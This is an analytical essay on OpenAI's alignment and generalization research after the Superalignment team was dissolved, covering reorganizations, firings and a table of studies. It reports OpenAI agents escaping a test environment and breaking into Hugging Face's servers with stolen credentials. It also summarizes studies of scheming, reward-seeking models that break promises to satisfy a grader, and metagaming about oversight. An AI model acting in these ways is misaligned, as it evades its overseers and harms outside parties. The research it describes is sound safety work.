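Since OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, at least four groups at the company have studied how trained behaviour generalizes: alignment researchers, the Safety Systems team, interpretability researchers and people who work on health. No single team took over from Superalignment, and members of these groups often wrote papers together. In 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems left, the company placed its safety teams under a research executive, and it fired two researchers who had co-written the March midtraining study.

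In *Hello World*, the December 2025 post that opened its alignment research blog, OpenAI names two dedicated teams, Alignment and Safety Systems, but calls alignment and safety research "the shared work of many teams". OpenAI meant the blog for findings too early or narrow for a full paper, including some it would not otherwise have published. The midtraining study and a summary of the June study of beneficial traits appeared there.

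### Which group did which study

Burns and colleagues identified themselves as the Superalignment Generalization team. Later authors tend to give only the company's name, as Jagadeesh and colleagues do in the June 2026 paper. The authors in this table are documented, but the last column is inferred from their other work or from the subject of the study.

| Study | Clue to who did it | Likely group |
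|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment, 2024 | The head of Safety Systems was an author | Safety Systems, with alignment researchers |
| Persona features, 2025 | One author had helped build OpenAI's earlier sparse autoencoders | Interpretability researchers |
| Anti-scheming training, 2025 | OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on an alignment problem | Alignment researchers |
| Confession training, 2025 | An author of the weak-to-strong paper led it | Alignment researchers |
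| IH-Challenge, 2026 | It continues work by two heads of Safety Systems | Safety Systems |
| Alignment midtraining, 2026 | Two authors call themselves safety and alignment employees | Alignment researchers |
| Beneficial traits, 2026 | Several authors work on health | Health researchers, with Safety Systems |

The interpretability work most clearly continues Superalignment's research. Tom Dupré la Tour co-wrote the team's June 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, the 2025 study that used one to find the toxic persona, and the follow-up that traced bad answers to individual latents.

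Manas Joglekar is a similar link on the alignment side, since he worked on the weak-to-strong paper, then on deliberative alignment, and then led the work on confessions. Apollo certainly took part in the anti-scheming study, but only the study's subject suggests which OpenAI group did.

Safety Systems did its own research before Superalignment ended. Lilian Weng ran the team until 2024, when Johannes Heidecke succeeded her, and both co-wrote the original paper on ranking instructions. Heidecke's work covered model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Rule-based rewards score a model's replies against written rules, much as the reward model does in deliberative alignment.

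Some of this research has come from health researchers. Rahul Arora and Karan Singhal, two authors of the June study, had earlier led HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that models trained on a lot of health data did especially well on separate tests of alignment and safety. They were surprised that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations alone improved behaviour on other subjects, and this finding partly inspired the study.

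The table is only approximate because the groups overlap. Akshay Jagadeesh led the June study and was one of the nine people who wrote the midtraining study. Heidecke helped write both the June study and the 2025 study on persona features. The June study also acknowledges help from Dupré la Tour and from several people who work on alignment.

### Mission Alignment

News reports often name a different team, Mission Alignment, as Superalignment's successor. On 25 September 2024, Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead this new team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Achiam became "chief futurist".

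The name "Mission Alignment" can be confusing, because "alignment" here means a company's loyalty to its mission, whereas Superalignment was about the behaviour of AI systems. The Next Web nevertheless calls Mission Alignment "Superalignment's successor". Some coverage of the team's closure quoted an OpenAI job posting about getting AI to follow human intent in adversarial and high-stakes situations. That work differs from the job Platformer describes, but closely matches the account of alignment research in OpenAI's introductory blog post, which advertised jobs on the Alignment team while Mission Alignment still existed.

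There is no sign that Mission Alignment published research on generalization. Achiam did not co-author either of the 2026 blog studies, which both came out after his team had closed. Some of the team's seven members may have contributed to other papers, but nothing in Platformer's account suggests that they did.

Superalignment's real successors are therefore the alignment and interpretability researchers who stayed, together with colleagues who had never been on the team.

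OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) lists Superalignment and AGI Readiness among the safety structures OpenAI had dismantled. It leaves out Mission Alignment, which The Next Web had called Superalignment's successor a month earlier.

### Safety moves under research

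In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of Safety Systems. Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a replacement.

Chen wrote that it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" and to have an earlier role in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI had defended dissolving the Superalignment team in much the same way. Critics of the new structure reply that a safety team inside the research organization is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less power to delay a product.

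The new managers did know this research well. Glaese, Jain and Heidecke had all co-written "Deliberative Alignment", a paper on the company's main safety-training method. That answers a worry about expertise but not the critics' point about independence, because a manager responsible for both research and safety still has to settle any conflict between them.

Other people with safety roles left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, as well as Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Senior business executives were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios attributes the changes mainly to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Many of the departures had nothing to do with safety, so their number alone is weak evidence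 about OpenAI's commitment to it.

Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganization. The reorganization bears more directly on this research than the departure of an ethics chief or a futurist does.

### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff on existing teams.

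An OpenAI spokesperson denied this on 18 August, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, but the accounts differ on whether the result is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, no longer runs a single team covering all the risks. He stayed at the company but moved to a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves.

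The timing drew attention because OpenAI had just disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Then in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical. So OpenAI could still act on a warning after the change, although it has not said who decided to slow the work.

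The Preparedness team mostly tested what models can do. What happened to the team matters to generalization research only indirectly, because the studies of how trained behaviour generalizes came from other groups or from authors working across several groups.

### The October firings

The Hugging Face incident also led to the dispute that most directly involved people who study generalization. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, as Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. This is how Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe their work and defend their conduct:

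- **Tomek Korbak** led the midtraining study. He was also the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He writes that he made every effort to follow the company's policies as they then stood.
- **Mikita Balesni**, another author of the midtraining study, had been a founding member of Apollo Research. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
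- **Jasmine Wang** co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Wang had also helped launch the research blog, which she announced on X. She is not the Wang who led the study of persona features.

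OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what each person had done.

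In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak and Balesni don't deny sharing information with outsiders, but they deny that doing so went beyond their jobs. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, since a company can have clear rules about confidential information without having worked out how they apply to an outside investigator. Jasmine Wang's case depends instead on whether she opened the email by accident.

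Neither side has published the policies, the findings of OpenAI's investigation or the messages to METR, which are the only evidence that could settle whether the three broke the rules.

Balesni made the more serious accusation that OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He presented this as his belief, and it does not appear in the joint letter. The letter gives some support to OpenAI's denial, because the three write that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until their dismissal. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But the firings could discourage close work with outside evaluators even if OpenAI tolerates internal criticism.

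The researchers say this was already happening, and that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work as they had before. They also deny leaking information to a news site about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and say that a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo was never put to them.

To support future safety work, they recommend that OpenAI keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also want the company to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

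OpenAI thus lost two of the nine authors of the midtraining study within seven months of publishing it. Jagadeesh was among the other seven.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson chose to leave in the same period, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken", in an interview by Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

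Robinson argued in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

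He objected in particular to releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. This is partly an argument about generalization, since a safeguard built after one failure helps with the next only if it carries over.

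Robinson's job was to report on safety, and he is not an author of the midtraining study or the beneficial-traits study. His resignation is evidence about the company more than about the research. News reports did not connect the resignation to the firings.

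## Did the reorganizations change what OpenAI studied and published?

OpenAI published more studies of generalization after it dissolved the Superalignment team than before, but on different questions. The team had studied how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. After the team was dissolved, OpenAI's researchers mostly studied how training affects the company's existing models. The departures of 2024 explain fairly well why the weak-to-strong work stopped, but not why researchers took up the new subjects, which followed the arrival of reasoning models and the discovery of emergent misalignment.

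### The publication record

The table lists 13 studies in which OpenAI researchers tested how the effects of training carry over to new cases or looked for the causes inside the model. It leaves out incident reports and work on helping people grade model outputs, such as CriticGPT. "None known" means only that no release has been found.

| Date and subject | Question | Models | Form | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
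| Dec 2023, weak-to-strong | Can a model outperform the weaker one that supervises it? | GPT-4 family | Peer-reviewed paper | Code |
| Apr 2024, instruction hierarchy | Does training to rank instructions help against new attacks? | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Preprint | None known |
| Dec 2024, deliberative alignment | Does reasoning about rules help with unfamiliar requests? | o-series | Preprint | None known |
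| June 2025, persona features | Why does narrow bad training spread? | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Peer-reviewed paper | Data |
| Sept 2025, anti-scheming | Does training against one kind of deception reduce others? | o3, o4-mini | Preprint | None known |
| Dec 2025, assistant features | Which features protect against misalignment? | GPT-4o | Blog post | None known |
| Dec 2025, latent attribution | Which features produce a given bad answer? | Fine-tuned OpenAI models | Blog post | None known |
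| Dec 2025, confessions | Can a model stay honest about its own bad answers? | GPT-5 Thinking | Preprint | None known |
| Mar 2026, midtraining | Do stories about good AIs improve behaviour? | Similar to o4-mini | Blog post | None known; used an outside group's data |
| Mar 2026, metagaming | Does capability training make models reason more about grading? | o3 and newer | Blog post | None known |
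| 2026, IH-Challenge | Does practice on simple conflicts carry over to safety? | GPT-5-Mini | Preprint | Data |
| June 2026, beneficial traits | Does rewarded good behaviour spread? | Unnamed | Preprint and blog post | None known |
| July 2026, reward-seeking | Does capability training make models follow the grader? | o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b | Preprint | None known |

OpenAI published three of these studies in the 18 months from July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team, to the end of 2024. It published the other ten in the next 23 months, but four of those appeared only on a blog it opened in December 2025. Without those four, the rate still rose from about one study every six months to one every four, but much of the apparent growth may come from the new blog. The counts are also small enough that including or excluding a few studies would change these rates.

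At least two of the studies, the weak-to-strong paper and the persona features paper, passed peer review. Some of the recent preprints may still pass.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's research more easily when it releases its code and models. OpenAI published the code for the weak-to-strong experiment, and other groups soon reproduced its basic effect in open models. The June 2026 study of beneficial traits would be much harder to check, because its model is unnamed and many of its evaluations are internal. Outsiders could repeat part of the July study because anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but they have no access to the o3 checkpoints.

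### From future models to current ones

The 2023 experiment used stand-ins for future models, while the later studies mostly use models that OpenAI sells or closely related ones. For example, Jagadeesh and colleagues also scored released models on their test of beneficial traits. Scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though recent models remained relatively weak on openness to correction.

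Most of these studies examine training designed to make a model behave better or worse. In 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research turned to ordinary capability training, which rewards a model for solving problems and isn't meant to change its character. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how models reason about the way they are graded or overseen. OpenAI's version of the post reports that this reasoning increased over some of the capability training of o3 and newer models, in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

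A model's reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that the grader affects its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a way to measure that effect. This is difficult because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims for what its developers intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They can be told apart only when what the grader rewards seems to differ from what the developers intended.

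The researchers created such conflicts by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If these claims had appeared only in the prompt, the model might not have believed them, or might have recognized a test and given the answer it thought the testers wanted.

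Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a checkpoint from late in o3's capability training, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

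One possible explanation is that more training simply made the model more responsive to whatever it had read. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used documents about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

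Deliberately training a model to reward hack had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so these results don't show that the o3 OpenAI released would break promises in this way. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. But the study raises a doubt about much of the other work in the table. If a model follows whatever it believes the grader rewards, safety training may only teach it what is rewarded in certain situations, and it could still behave badly when it thinks nobody is grading.

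The July study also revisits Burns and colleagues' worry that a superhuman model would give the answer its human grader would give. Højmark and colleagues measured something close to this in an existing model, using an automated grader instead of a person. OpenAI had stopped publishing weak-to-strong experiments, but some of its researchers were still working on the problem those experiments were meant to address.

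### What stopped and what continued

The clearest loss is that no later study in the table trains a strong model on a weak model's labels or makes the improvements that Burns and colleagues called for. OpenAI also stopped comparing supervisors and students across a wide range of sizes. Those comparisons were the team's main evidence about how supervision might work as models improved.

The interpretability tools lasted longer, and OpenAI was still using the Superalignment team's sparse autoencoder methods in December 2025. None of the 2026 studies in the table is mainly about a model's internal features, but in September Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was pursuing monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity.

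OpenAI's researchers have also kept reusing one another's tests. The midtraining study's test of general misalignment came partly from the persona-features study, its scheming tests from the work with Apollo, and its impossible coding tasks from earlier work that included the confessions study. This reuse gives the later research some continuity, even though no single team was responsible for it.

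OpenAI has also kept the Superalignment team's plan for an automated alignment researcher. In 2026, Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher, and "iterating with it on the alignment problem", as part of the first of OpenAI's three priorities. The plan still depends on people being able to trust research they can't fully check.

### The Alignment Research Blog

In the blog's opening post, OpenAI compares it to a "lab notebook" and says it will include work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". On launch day, a researcher who had joined the Alignment team the previous January said the blog was needed because much of the company's safety research had no suitable place to be published. The researcher had found more of this research than they expected, but it was often too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers did not use the online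 forum where other labs post such work.

The blog lets OpenAI publish work like the midtraining study, whose mostly negative result, from single training runs, would probably have been hard to turn into a conference paper. OpenAI has also used the blog to admit at least one error. In 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models during training, against its own policy. It found no clear sign that this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring.

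These posts are useful to other researchers, but a company blog also improves the company's reputation, as a Google DeepMind researcher pointed out when OpenAI's blog opened. OpenAI chooses what appears there, and no outside reviewer has to approve it.

Five of the studies in the table appeared on the blog in its first seven months: two in December, two in March and one in June. No generalization experiment has turned up there since 18 June 2026. A version of OpenAI's blog page from September or later features two items. One describes LASER, a method for picking conversations worth using in safety evaluations, and the other is Pachocki's essay, which discusses generalization but reports no experiment.

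The newest entries on two other OpenAI pages also include no study of generalization. The latest entries on the *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November concern monitoring, cybersecurity, misuse, safety reports on new models and an updated set of rules for model behaviour. At the start of December, the newest items on the research page covered topics that included protein design, computer chips and the use of coding agents in AI research.

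All three pages show only a selection, so they could omit a study. The gap is also too short to mean much. Excluding the weak-to-strong paper, the first two studies of 2024 were eight months apart, and the persona-features paper came six months after the second.

### Loss of people and computing power

There is no known direct sequel from OpenAI to the weak-to-strong paper since most of the researchers who wrote it left, and Leike and Kirchner returned to the subject at Anthropic. We would expect both if the reorganizations caused the change in OpenAI's research.

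A shortage of computing power should have had a different effect, pushing researchers towards experiments that needed less of it. There is little sign of this. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice takes fairly little computing power, but training a large autoencoder takes a lot, and the 2026 studies of midtraining and beneficial traits both included reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have refused the Superalignment team computing power and later given it to other researchers whose work was closer to its products, but the published studies could not confirm that.

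Losing people can explain why a line of research ended, but not why OpenAI began several others. OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, after all but the last study in the table had appeared. That move and the October firings can't have caused a change that was already visible in 2025, though they could affect what OpenAI publishes in 2027.

### Changes in the field

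The dates best fit the explanation that researchers were responding to new discoveries and new kinds of model, since their studies came soon after these appeared. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and OpenAI published its own study of it four months later. Tice and colleagues published their work on stories about AI in 2026, and OpenAI had tested the same documents on a larger model by March of that year.

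Reasoning models had a wider influence. Pachocki says the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up these models came in mid-2023, about when the company announced the Superalignment team. OpenAI released o1 the following year. Deliberative alignment then relied on the model's ability to reason about rules, and the anti-scheming study relied on researchers' ability to read that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues studied the heavy reinforcement learning that produces these models, and would have had no such training run to study in 2023.

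This explanation accounts less well for the research OpenAI dropped. Better models made the supervision problem more urgent, so they gave OpenAI little reason to stop working on it. Anthropic saw the same discoveries and still returned to weak-to-strong training.

Part of the apparent shift may also predate the reorganizations. Even in 2023, many more people at OpenAI worked on aligning current models than on the Superalignment team. Wallace and colleagues published their study of instruction ranking in April 2024, a month before the team ended. After May, OpenAI lost much of that team, while researchers who worked on current models kept publishing. OpenAI's publications would then seem to show a change of interest even if few researchers had changed their interests.

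### Safety research inside model development

OpenAI explains the reorganizations by saying that safety research works better when it is part of building models. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the 2026 changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. If this view shaped the research, the studies should use production models and realistic training, and their results should affect how OpenAI builds its next models.

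The setups do fit, because the midtraining and beneficial-traits studies both used realistic versions of OpenAI's own training. The company's research leaders also took an interest. Both posts thank Pachocki for his help or comments, and the June post also thanks Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Mia Glaese, who soon after took charge of research and safety.

Safety findings have also changed OpenAI's plans for training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes strengthening the company's safeguards "across all stages of the training process". In a statement quoted by Zvi, Pachocki said OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while the company used smaller runs to help gather more evidence of alignment. Integrated safety research is supposed to influence training in this way, though an escape by OpenAI's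 own agents helped prompt the changes.

The dates give this explanation less support, because the view is older than the change. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) already argued that OpenAI could learn what works by trying to align highly capable systems. OpenAI held that view both when it set up a separate Superalignment team in 2023 and when it closed the team ten months later, so the view alone can't explain both decisions. OpenAI may have come to believe it more strongly, or may have used it to justify changes made for other reasons.

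The view also affects which questions researchers think are worth asking. When the blog opened, one reader objected that OpenAI described its aim as developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, instead of first finding out whether anyone could do so safely. An OpenAI safety researcher replied that the best evidence would come from studying one approach as the company pursued it, but admitted that this was riskier than settling the question first. Researchers who reason this way will naturally prefer to experiment on current models rather than on stand-ins for future ones.

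The three explanations are compatible. Departures best explain why the weak-to-strong experiments ended, while outside discoveries and reasoning models explain which subjects OpenAI studied next. OpenAI's preference for integrated research helps explain why the new experiments so closely resemble its ordinary training. The evidence for this last explanation is the weakest, since researchers at any AI company might use its production models simply because they have them.

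### What outsiders cannot see

The table records what OpenAI published, which may differ a lot from what it studied. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra benefits from "important advancements we have been working on for a long time", but doesn't say what they are. Jagadeesh and colleagues give no figures for their observation about models trained on a lot of health data. OpenAI may also have continued its weak-to-strong experiments in private, or tried them on newer models and found that they failed.

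OpenAI could also have changed what it published without changing what it studied. A company that treats its training methods as trade secrets has a reason to withhold alignment results that improve its products, and integrating safety work with model development could make such results more common. The blog, on the other hand, makes small or negative results easier to share. Outsiders don't know how much research OpenAI does in total, so they can't tell whether the share it publishes has risen or fallen.

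The reasons for individual decisions are hard to establish because OpenAI has not published how much computing power each project received, how many people worked on generalization each year, or which proposals its managers turned down. Those records would show whether researchers lost interest in studying how to supervise smarter models or no longer had the means to do so.
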